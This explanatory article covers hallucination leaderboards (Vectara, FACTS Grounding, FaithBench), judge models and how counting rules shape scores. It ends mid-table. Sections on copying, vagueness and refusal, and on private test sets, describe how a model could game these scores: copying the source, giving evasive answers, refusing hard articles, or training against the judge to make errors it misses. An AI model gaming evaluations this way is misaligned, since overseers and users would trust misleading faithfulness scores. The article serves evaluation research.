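# Hallucination leaderboards and the judge models behind them

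## What a hallucination score claims to measure

A hallucination leaderboard is a public ranking of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by how often they produce unsupported statements. The score is often a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's responses (or, on some leaderboards, of its individual claims or answers) that count as hallucinated. The software company Vectara has kept such a ranking since 2023, and *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced another from Google. These scores matter to a company that wants a model to summarize its contracts or answer customers from its manuals. They can be hard to interpret because "hallucination" covers two different failings, and another model, rather than a person, usually decides whether one has occurred.

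### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

Suppose we ask a model to summarize the following text using only the information in it: "The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth. It opened in March 1890." Its response might contain any of these four sentences.

| Sentence in the response | Relation to the source document | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in the nineteenth century. | Supported | Yes | Yes |
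| The bridge opened in 1980. | Contradicted | No | No |
| The bridge is made of steel. | Added | No | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel designed the bridge. | Added | No | No |

Faithfulness, or groundedness, means that the source document, the text the model must stick to, supports everything in the response. Factuality means that the response is true of the world. The first sentence is both faithful and factual. The source never uses the words "nineteenth century", but a reader can derive them from the date. The sentence about steel is true, but nothing in the source supports it, so on a strict reading it is unsupported content just as much as the sentence about Eiffel.

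If the source had misprinted the date as 1980, a summary repeating the misprint would be faithful but false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the reverse. If a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination relative to that passage, even though it is true.

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, count a true sentence as an error if the source document doesn't support it, and argue that this makes the task better defined. Judging whether a statement is true of the world depends partly on what the person checking it knows and believes, whereas the source document gives every checker the same text to compare it with. The strict rule also has a practical purpose, because someone reading a summary of a contract wants to know what is in that contract, and a correct remark about contracts in general could mislead them.

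Faithfulness can only be measured against a document. Closed-book questions, which the model answers from memory, don't come with one, so the answers are usually tested for factuality instead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later and broader Google suite, therefore scores answers from a supplied document and answers from memory separately.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

An older distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, cuts across this one. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC news articles, four from different summarization systems and one from the BBC itself. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs and marked every span of words the article did not support. They classified each span as intrinsic if it misused material in the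 article, or extrinsic if it added material that was not there.

One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan. A system that wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" made an intrinsic error, because the article contains a basis for each word but not for the combination. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", where "Nigel" is an extrinsic error. A third gave the year of the election as "2016", which is also extrinsic, even though it is correct. People often say that intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic ones add to it. This is close enough for most purposes, but the Khan example is not strictly a contradiction, because the article does not say that he had ever been mayor.

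For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of summaries were free of unsupported content. Also counting summaries whose unsupported content all three annotators found to be true raised the figure to 34.7%. The rise is modest because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. However, these systems date from 2020, and the best one, which was pretrained on a large body of general text, also added true information most often. The gap is probably wider for current models, which encode far more factual knowledge.

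By the same standard, 76.9% of the BBC's own sentences contained unsupported content, nearly all of it extrinsic. The journalists had written them as introductions to the articles and included background that the articles did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues assumed these sentences were true and did not check them. So honest, competent writers can produce a high rate of unfaithful summaries, and the researchers favoured accepting additions that are true and make a summary better. They reported that their field had no consensus on this. It still has none, and leaderboards differ on which additions they accept.

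Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. Honovich and colleagues use "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. Jacovi and colleagues say their leaderboard tests factuality with respect to a given context, which means the same as faithfulness. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Bao and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for false additions and call true ones benign.

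The largest departure comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data and excludes factuality from the concept. Its example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had held the Games that summer, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data. The distinction is sensible for people who build models, since ignorance and invention need different remedies. It is hard for outsiders to apply because hardly any of them can inspect the training data, so *HalluLens* uses Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. It is safest for leaderboard readers to ignore the label and find out what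 the judge compared the response with.

### From source to score

Whatever they call the thing they measure, leaderboards share one chain:

source document or question → instruction → response → judge's verdict → counting rule → score

The instruction specifies what the model should do with the source and whether it may draw on anything else. The model then writes a response or abstains by declining to answer or summarize. A judge model compares the response with the source document or a known correct answer and returns a verdict. The counting rule combines hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one figure and determines how abstentions are treated.

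A change at any link can move the score even if the model under test stays the same. For example, if the instruction about the Forth Bridge had been to write a short introduction for tourists, the sentence about steel would have been acceptable. The counting rule also matters. If the four sentences in the table made up a single response, counting responses would give a hallucination rate of 100%, because the one response contains unsupported content. Counting sentences would give 75%, or 50% if true additions were allowed.

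*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores units smaller than a sentence, because about 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in its test mixed supported and unsupported information. It breaks each generated biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and computes the share that Wikipedia supports. In the paper's illustration, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10%, where an all-or-nothing rule would give both zero. The average covers only the biographies the model wrote. ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of the people it was asked about, which Min and colleagues note presumably improved its score.

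### Why a model does the judging

Having people judge the responses is the obvious method, but it is expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography their annotators checked. At that rate, checking the 6,500 biographies they wanted to score, from 13 models, would have cost $26,000. A leaderboard would have to pay again for every batch of new models, and Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that Vectara's already covered more than 130 models.

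Human annotators also disagree. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to buy labels from crowd workers but gave up because the quality was too low. They cite earlier work in which agreement reached a respectable coefficient of 0.75, where 1 is perfect, only with twelve annotations per example. Specialists do better after discussion. Bao and colleagues employed eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection. When the annotators worked alone in the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, but it rose considerably after they discussed their differences. The reference labels, which are the human verdicts researchers use to check a judge model, therefore contain errors. Honovich and colleagues rechecked 100 random examples from published datasets and found 10 with the wrong label,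 and *Averaging Bias* (2026) questions whether human faithfulness labels are reliable at the sentence level.

Automatic measures existed long before hallucination scores, but they measured something other than faithfulness. ROUGE, the standard one for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary can share nearly all of the reference's wording and still have the wrong name in it. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores had a correlation of less than 0.2 with human judgments of faithfulness.

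Textual entailment did better in the same comparison, at 0.43. In this older language-processing task, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the source document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis, entailment closely resembles faithfulness. Still, the first attempts were disappointing. Kryściński and colleagues tried models trained on existing entailment and fact-checking data and got about 52%, where guessing gives 50%. They then made their own training data from sentences in news articles. They paraphrased some by translating them into another language and back, and introduced errors into others by swapping a name, number or pronoun or by inserting a negation. A model trained to tell the correct sentences from the incorrect ones reached 74%. It is an early example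 of a trained classifier, a judge model built only to score whether one text supports another.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) explains why plain entailment had worked poorly. The models had been trained on pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one of the paper's examples, a model given a complete document and a three-sentence summary puts the probability of entailment at 0.91, although the document does not support the third sentence. SummaC instead scores every document sentence against every summary sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. In the example, these scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which makes the unsupported third sentence easy to identify. The simpler of the paper's two methods then averages the three scores to 0.67, which obscures the problem again. Honovich and colleagues suggest that taking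 the minimum might catch small errors better but cause more false alarms.

Laban and colleagues also tested the 2019 classifier on six datasets. It scored 76% on the dataset its makers had built but averaged 63% overall, so a judge's accuracy on one collection of texts is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Prompted judges arrived in 2023. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) did no training. They gave ChatGPT an article and a summary, explained that consistency means that "all information in the summary is supported by the article", and asked for a yes or a no. When also asked to reason step by step, ChatGPT matched or beat the specialized methods on three of the six datasets. Its mistakes were mostly in accepting inconsistent summaries. On five of the six datasets it passed more than 95% of the consistent summaries,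 but it missed many of the inconsistent ones. For example, one article reported that people on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income, and ChatGPT passed a summary that dropped the words "half of". Luo and colleagues suspect that it relied on similarity of wording.

### Grading the judge

A single accuracy figure doesn't show that kind of bias, so researchers report both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of supported responses that it passes. The reference labels determine which responses count as supported.

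The counts below come from Tamber and colleagues, who asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to judge summaries that people had already labelled. For each summary, the judge also saw nine other summaries of the same article with their human labels.

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Supported | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Sensitivity is 322/396, or 81.3%, and specificity is 176/203, or 86.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 84.0%. The calculation leaves out 151 summaries that the annotators labelled benign or questionable. A judge is most likely to err on these, so the figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy.

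Balanced accuracy averages the two rates instead of counting correct verdicts because datasets are lopsided. In the six that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of consistent summaries runs from 6.6% to 90.6%. A judge that passes every summary would be right 6.6% of the time on the first of these and 90.6% on the last, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% on both, the same as random guessing. Some papers treat "accurate" as the positive verdict, as Jacovi and colleagues do, which swaps the names of the two rates, so it is worth checking which verdict is positive before comparing error rates from different sources.

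Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a judge tends to make. A judge that misses 40% of unsupported responses but never flags a supported one scores 80%, and so does a judge that catches every unsupported response but wrongly flags 40% of the supported ones. If used for a leaderboard, the first judge would make models look more faithful than they are, and the second would make them look less faithful.

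## How two leaderboards turn documents into scores

Vectara's leaderboard has every model summarize texts and uses a trained classifier to judge the summaries. Google's leaderboard, FACTS Grounding, pairs each document with its own request and averages the scores from several language models prompted to act as judges. The two leaderboards also treat refusals and evasive answers differently, and this difference alone can reverse the order of two models.

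### Vectara's first version

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents. A search engine finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, the post that launched Vectara's leaderboard in November 2023, argues that the language model in such a system mostly summarizes search results, so its faithfulness as a summarizer should predict its faithfulness when it answers users. This seems reasonable, though the test gives the model a single coherent text, while search results are often several passages that overlap or conflict.

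The test used about 1,000 texts, mostly from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, report a median length of 217 words, and a quarter of the texts had about 42 words or fewer. The prompt instructed each model to write a concise summary "covering the core pieces of information", using only the passage. HHEM, Vectara's classifier, then compared each summary with its source.

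One 35-word text reports that police found plants in "an elaborate grow house" near Ashbourne and arrested a man in his late forties. PaLM, a Google model of the time, wrote that they were cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. Vectara counts both details as additions, although most readers would have guessed that the plants were cannabis. PaLM's chat version received a single sentence about the Bollywood director Veeru Devgan and returned a paragraph about his films and family, some of it wrong.

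Vectara's first table covered eleven models, with hallucination rates from 3.0% for GPT-4 to 27.2% for PaLM's chat version. Some models had refused to summarize ordinary news articles that mentioned violence or a porn site. Vectara reported each model's answer rate, the share of texts it summarized, and computed hallucination rates only on texts that every model had summarized. In August 2025, Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* page on GitHub gave the number of such texts as 831 out of 1,000.

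Using the same texts for every model makes the comparison fair. But if Vectara applied this rule strictly, it would have to drop any text that a newly added model refused for every model, so the other models' rates could change.

By August 2025 the test had become too easy. The table of 12 August lists 25 models with rates below 2%. Finix-S1-32B, from the Chinese company Ant Group, was first with 0.6%, or about 5 of the 831 summaries. Grok-2 was twenty-fifth with 1.9%, or about 16 summaries, a difference of only about 11. GPT-3.5, which was already in the 2023 table, also had 1.9%, while Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4 had 4.8%.

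The 2023 and 2025 tables also can't be compared with each other, because Vectara replaced the judge with a newer version of HHEM between them. Claude 2's hallucination rate rose from 8.5% to 17.4% and the smallest Llama 2 model's from 5.6% to 11.3%, while GPT-4's fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. Each model's average summary length and answer rate are identical in both tables, so Vectara almost certainly kept the old summaries and scored them again. The set of shared texts may also have changed slightly, but that could hardly have caused a rate to double.

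### Vectara's second version

Vectara introduced a new dataset in late 2025, citing the clustering at the top of the table as one reason. It contains 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words). Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news article in which the writer describes having panic attacks. Its high-complexity example, from an electronic device's manual, explains how the voltages on a row of pins determine the order in which the device tries to start up. Vectara does not publish the articles, which span ten subject areas, including law, medicine, finance and sport.

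The instruction is now stricter. A model must use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. It must omit any preamble, keep the passage's tone and limit the summary to 20% of the original length. If the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient, the model should reply only "I am unable to summarize this text."

Taken literally, the ban on inference would rule out some faithful sentences. For example, if the source gives the Forth Bridge's opening date only as "March 1890", saying that it opened in the nineteenth century would be an inference, though the judge might well accept it. The length limit is also a large change, since it would have allowed 43 words for the median text in the old dataset, where GPT-4o's summaries averaged 78. The new instruction also drops the request to cover the core information, so a summary can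 now leave out the main point and still comply fully.

Scoring takes three steps:

1. The model under test summarizes each article or declines to.
2. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The number of hallucinated summaries, divided by the number of articles the model summarized, is its hallucination rate.

For example, a model that summarized 7,500 of the 7,731 articles, with 750 summaries scoring below 0.5, would have a hallucination rate of 10% and an answer rate of 97%. The rate counts a summary that scores 0.49 as a hallucination but not one that scores 0.51. It also doesn't reflect how many errors a summary contains, so one wrong date can raise the rate as much as a page of made-up claims.

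In the third step, Vectara now divides by the number of articles each model summarized, whereas the first version divided by the number that all the models summarized. This solves the problem of the shrinking set, but two models with different answer rates are no longer scored on the same articles.

Rates rose sharply. The best model at the launch was Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 3.3%. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Some models also changed places. In the August table, GPT-5 had a lower rate than Flash-Lite at its high reasoning setting (1.4% against 2.9%) but a higher rate at its minimal setting (4.9%). By December, GPT-5 was far behind Flash-Lite.

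Vectara attributes the higher rates to longer and more difficult articles, and within the new dataset such articles are associated with higher rates. However, the instruction and the treatment of refusals also changed, so comparing the two tables cannot show how much each change contributed.

Vectara has continued to update the second version. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, the software agency's profile of the project, dates the latest update to 11 May 2026 and lists more than 100 models, with HHEM-2.3 as the judge. The 2025 figures show how the test behaves, but they are too old to use for choosing a model.

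### FACTS Grounding

A company that uses a language model on its documents will want more than summaries, and FACTS Grounding tests other requests too. Jacovi and colleagues had outside annotators find documents on the web and write requests that a reader could answer from them. The researchers checked every example by hand and kept 1,719, publishing 860 and holding back 859. Each example has a document, a user's request and a system instruction, which a developer sets before the user writes anything. In this benchmark, the instruction always limits the model to information in the document.

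In one example, the user asks what a study of pregnancies in women over 40 found about three kinds of complication. In another, the user asks which famous economists a document about economic systems mentions. The system instruction for the second request requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, so the model must use a format that hardly suits the question.

Only 3.8% of the requests are for a plain summary. Fact finding makes up 31.6%, and another 29.7% involve finding something and summarizing it. The rest include comparing concepts, listing pros and cons, and explaining terms. Medical and legal documents make up about half the set. The longest documents run to 32,000 tokens, as in Vectara's second version, but the mean is only 2,500, or perhaps four pages. The annotators avoided requests that called for creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning.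 This helps keep the score a measure of faithfulness, but it also leaves out much of what people use the strongest models for.

In FACTS Grounding, a judge model marks a response accurate only if the prompt, which includes the document, supports every claim that needs support. Greetings and similar remarks don't need any. One unsupported claim fails a response of any length. Vectara applies the same rule but reports the share of responses that fail, while FACTS Grounding reports the share that pass.

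In 2024 the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used models from three companies to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses it marks accurate, and the leaderboard averages the three scores. A response that two judges pass and one fails therefore counts as two thirds of an accurate response, rather than a whole one as it would under a majority vote. The judges' standards differed a good deal. On the public half, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview before any deduction for evasive answers, and GPT-4o passed 50.1% of them.

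*The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a second version from December 2025, which keeps all the requests but uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a slightly different judging prompt. Of the fifteen models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2% and o4-mini last with 29.3%. The best score in 2024 was 83.6%. The judges changed and no model appears in both tables, so the lower top score doesn't show that models became less faithful.

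### Copying, vagueness and refusal

Faithfulness is easy to achieve if nothing else matters, because a model can copy the source, say very little about it or decline to answer without adding anything unsupported.

Copying the source is the simplest way to get a low hallucination rate. A summary of the Forth Bridge text that repeated its first sentence would be perfectly faithful. In the questions and answers on its GitHub page, Vectara agreed that a program that copied and pasted from the source would have no hallucinations. It replied that the leaderboard measures factual consistency and not the quality of summaries, that a model that only copied would do badly at everything else, and that nobody should use the score on its own. This is fair, but people do quote hallucination rates on their own, and a model need not copy everything to benefit. One that stays close to the source's wording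 tends to have a lower rate than one that rephrases and condenses, even though rephrasing and condensing are more useful in a summarizer.

The 20% limit in the second version forbids copying a whole article, but none of the three scoring steps checks it, so a model could ignore the limit without raising its hallucination rate. A reader could notice the copying from the average summary length, which Vectara also publishes. A model could also stay within the limit by copying one sentence in five. Wholesale copying is less of a threat in FACTS Grounding because the whole document would rarely be an acceptable answer. Copying the one relevant paragraph would often work, but it would also give the user what they asked for.

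Vague responses are more likely to pass because they make fewer claims, and each claim is another chance to make an error. Suppose each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported. A response with twenty claims would then fail about 33% of the time, and one with five claims about 10%, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Brevity doesn't make up for a weak model, though. In Vectara's 2023 table, the ordinary version of PaLM wrote the shortest summaries, at 36 words on average, and still had the second-highest hallucination rate.

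Vectara's only check on vagueness is the average length. FACTS Grounding uses a second round of judging. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response, that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is faithful but names no reasons. The judge models therefore also decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. If they all decide that it does not, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate, even if it is entirely faithful.

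These are the 2024 scores, in percent, before and after this filter.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | −1.0 |
| o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | −0.4 |

Jacovi and colleagues put the reduction at 1% to 5%, but the average scores of the nine models they tested fell somewhat less, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The filter swapped the top two models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. The swap means little because they were 0.2 points apart before the filter and 0.7 after, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points.

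A small reduction could mean that the models rarely dodged a request, or that the filter rarely caught it when they did. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility judges on 450 responses with human labels and published two error rates for each judge. They don't say which verdict counts as positive, but the figures make most sense if it is "ineligible". On that reading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Because all three had to agree, the filter could catch no more than GPT-4o did, about one ineligible response in five.

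This may be partly because the judges saw only the request and the response, not the document. Jacovi and colleagues had tried including the document, but that reduced agreement with the human labels. Without it, a judge can recognize an empty answer but can't tell when a fluent one leaves out the main finding. The leniency was also deliberate, since the researchers wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on faithfulness. So the filter guards against crude attempts to game the test, but a slightly evasive model will probably keep its advantage.

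Tamber and colleagues report that the first version of Vectara's leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. A longer refusal would presumably have gone to HHEM as if it were a summary. The newer instruction makes refusals easier to detect because it gives models a fixed seven-word sentence to use, and a program can look for that exact wording.

Counting refusals is the harder problem. Suppose a test has 100 texts, 80 easy and 20 hard. Model A summarizes all of them and hallucinates in 2 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones. Model B also hallucinates in 2 of the easy ones but refuses all the hard ones. Their hallucination rates (failure rates in the last row) depend on how refusals are counted.

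| Counting rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only texts that both summarized (Vectara, first version) | 2/80 = 2.5% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| All texts that the model itself summarized (Vectara, second version) | 10/100 = 10% | 2/80 = 2.5% |
| All texts, with refusals as failures (FACTS Grounding) | 10/100 = 10% | 22/100 = 22% |

Depending on the rule, Model B ties with Model A, wins easily or loses badly. Each rule is defensible. Someone who will read the source whenever the model declines may prefer B because the summaries it does produce are more reliable. A may be better in an automated system where nobody can step in. FACTS Grounding's severe treatment of refusals is justifiable because the annotators wrote requests that the documents could answer and the researchers removed unreadable files, so a refusal is hardly ever the right response. Vectara's second instruction expressly permits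 refusal when a text is insufficient, so it would be odd to penalize a model for refusing then.

Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, and publishes the answer rate so that readers can notice. Its chart of the 25 best models at the launch included only those that had answered at least 95% of the time, which limits the effect of refusals but doesn't remove it. If a model with a rate of 3.3% had refused 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated on every one, its rate over the whole set would have been 8.1%. That is a worst case, but the increase of 4.8 percentage points is much larger than the gaps between the models near the top.

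Models do not appear to have gained much by refusing to answer. In 2023 Vectara noticed that some models with the lowest answer rates also hallucinated the most. That pattern had disappeared by August 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of only 89.5%. Kimi K2's refusals could not have given it an easier set of articles than its rivals under the shared-texts rule then in force, though they could under the present rule.

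### Private test sets

Vectara published the texts and summaries from the first version of its leaderboard. DEV.co notes that it keeps the second version's articles private to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on the test because its developers trained it on the test material, or tuned it until it scored well, without making it more faithful in general. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on text from all over the web, which will sooner or later include a published test set.

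The openness of the first version let researchers check its judge. FaithBench took 75 of its articles on which automatic judges often disagreed, and had people label summaries of them from ten models. Tamber and colleagues then used those labels to measure how often HHEM and other judges were wrong. Some of the people involved worked at Vectara, but anyone could have done the same. For the second version, the company has published the instruction and the cut-off, but outsiders have to take the rest on trust. They can't look at a summary that HHEM flagged and decide whether it deserved the flag, and a hospital or law firm can't find out whether the medical or legal articles resemble its own documents.

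As a compromise, FACTS Grounding makes only half of its requests public. Anyone can read these 860 requests and run them on a model, while the private half is harder to train on. *The FACTS Leaderboard* adds that Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, runs all the evaluations, so developers can't submit their own scores. However, the published score averages both halves, so a model trained on the public half would still gain from it.

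Comparing scores on the two halves could also reveal overfitting, because a model trained on the public requests should do better on them than on the private ones. In the 2024 results, averaged over the three judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 6.7 points higher on the public half and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.0 points higher. None of the other seven models differed by more than 2.3 points in either direction. Training on the public half can't explain the two larger gaps, because Google was only then releasing it. Jacovi and colleagues had divided the requests by balanced random sampling, so the halves should have been about equally hard. A five-point gap is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on the public requests.

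The documents came from the web, so many models will have seen some of them in training. Jacovi and colleagues give three reasons not to worry: the requests were new, the test measures whether a model's answer is based on the document rather than whether the model has already learned its contents, and all the leading models have trained on large amounts of web text, so none has a special advantage. The second reason seems the strongest. Familiarity with a document might even lower a model's score, if the model adds details from elsewhere in its training. The first reason has weakened, because the public requests have been on the web since December 2024 and version 2 reuses them.

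To test a commercial model on a private test set, the organizers also have to send the articles to the servers of the model's company, so the set is not completely private. The terms of service determine whether the company may keep the text.

Developers can use the same kind of judge even when the test articles are hidden. Anyone can download an open version of Vectara's HHEM, and Google has published its judging prompts and named its judge models, which developers can pay to use. A developer could generate summaries of any texts, score them with the judge and train a model to write summaries that score well. Vectara wrote in 2025 that none of the models on its leaderboard had been trained on HHEM's output, but that this might happen in future. Such training could make a model more faithful, or it could teach the model to make errors that the judge tends to miss.

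## Which content counts as unsupported

Most claims are easy to classify as supported or unsupported, but some are borderline. A single unsupported claim fails a response on both Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding, so whether a full page of text passes can depend on one borderline phrase. The examples below come from FaithBench, a dataset in which Bao and colleagues had people label such phrases. The labels were "unwanted" for a plain hallucination, "benign" for an addition that a reader would accept, and "questionable" for cases where people would disagree.

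| What is in dispute | Source document | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True background knowledge | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. | Benign |
| Plain inference | 60% of a university's students come from its own state, 23% are minorities, and international students come from 90 nations. | The university has a diverse student body. | Benign |
| Paraphrase that shifts strength | The film *Poseidon* had a budget of $160 million. | It had a production budget of $160 million. | Unwanted |
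| Rounding | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The train was almost 3 hours late. | Questionable |
| Reported speech | The Earth was believed flat. | The Earth was flat. | Unwanted |

Hardly anyone would object to "Joe", but once a judge accepts some background knowledge, it is hard to decide where to stop. The Forth Bridge text in the first section never mentions Scotland. A British reader would fill in the country without noticing, while a reader in Chile might learn it from the summary and wrongly assume that the document said so. Bao and colleagues ran into this problem in a trial run. Many summaries of sports articles depended on European sporting terms that their annotators didn't know, so the team removed such articles.

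Inferences range from certain to debatable. Placing 1890 in the nineteenth century requires no judgment, but describing a student body as "diverse" from its enrolment figures requires some. Bao and colleagues call that description reasonable, though the passage includes no assessment of diversity. A less generous reader could conclude that the student body is not diverse, because 60% of it comes from one state.

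One annotator assigned the *Poseidon* label, and Bao and colleagues publish the annotator's note with the data. The annotator points out that a film's budget may also cover distribution and advertising, so "production budget" is a narrower claim than the source makes. However, published film budgets usually leave out advertising, and someone in the trade might see no change in meaning. The annotator also labelled the phrase a contradiction, although it is compatible with the source. The same kind of shift can do harm elsewhere, for example if "may lower the risk of stroke" becomes "lowers the risk of stroke".

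Rounding is usually harmless, but it would matter to a passenger whose refund depended on a delay of three full hours. Another questionable case from Bao and colleagues is "last August" rewritten as "the August of last year". In an article written in October, "last August" could mean two months ago.

Reported speech can lead to errors by either the model or the judge. The model may drop the attribution, as in the flat Earth example, and so present someone's belief as fact. Or the model may report a false belief correctly, but the judge may count the falsehood as the model's error.

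### What the written rules allow

Vectara's current instruction bans inference and outside knowledge, which, read literally, rules out both "Joe" and "diverse". But Vectara gives that instruction to the model that writes the summary. The judge, HHEM, is a trained classifier that uses no written definition, so what it flags depends on the examples it learned from. A model can therefore break the rule without penalty, or follow it and still have its summary flagged.

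FACTS Grounding does include its rule in the judge's prompt. In the strictest of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024, the judge labels each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support. To label a sentence as supported, the judge must find "straightforward, indisputable evidence" in the document, and it may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". In the prompt's example, the document says only that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, so "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, while "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no support.

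"Joe" would presumably count as trivial, but the judge has to decide whether "in Scotland" does. The exemption is also open to interpretation, because it covers opinions and disclaimers as well as greetings. A judge could treat "the university has a diverse student body" as an opinion that needs no support or as an unsupported claim.

The three judges did not all use this wording. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on each judge and kept the one whose verdicts agreed best with human labels. According to their published results, that was the strict prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and a shorter one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The shorter prompt also has the judge check each sentence, but it doesn't mention trivial knowledge or sentences that need no support. The leaderboard's average therefore combined verdicts based on two different definitions of unsupported content.

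The prompt's wording affects the judge's verdicts. One of the rejected prompts has the same four labels but lacks the paragraph that demands strictness. With that prompt, GPT-4o passed 53% of the responses that people had marked inaccurate, compared with 32% with the strict prompt. The strict prompt also raised the share of accurate responses that GPT-4o wrongly failed from 12% to 17%. The two prompts differ in a few other details, so the paragraph may not account for the whole effect.

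### How FaithBench handles borderline cases

FaithBench doesn't try to settle such cases with one rule. Its labels keep them separate, so that a user can decide afterwards which ones to count. Bao and colleagues define the labels as follows:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that the passage does not support and that is not factual.
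- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, because people may classify it differently.

A summary with none of these is consistent.

The summaries came from the first version of Vectara's leaderboard. Bao and colleagues chose ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest recent model in each. They ran each article's ten summaries through five automatic judges: HHEM, two classifiers from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with prompts. They counted a summary as challenging if the judges disagreed on it, and kept the 115 articles with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. After discarding articles that needed specialist knowledge or contained stray captions and advertisements, they had 75 articles and 750 summaries.

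FaithBench uses hard cases because human review is expensive and automatic judges already catch the obvious errors. Its hallucination rates therefore don't estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Some of the texts were written to trick the models. One mentions "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, and then *Hourglass*, an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrongly wrote that the song appears on the album.

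At least two annotators, and usually three, read each summary. They marked every doubtful span, labeled it and were asked to explain why. Each annotator's verdict on a summary was the worst label they gave any span in it. Unwanted was the worst label, followed by questionable and then benign. The labels are ranked by how much harm they might do, so questionable counts as worse than benign, even though a benign span is definitely a hallucination and a questionable one may not be.

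Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Categories compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
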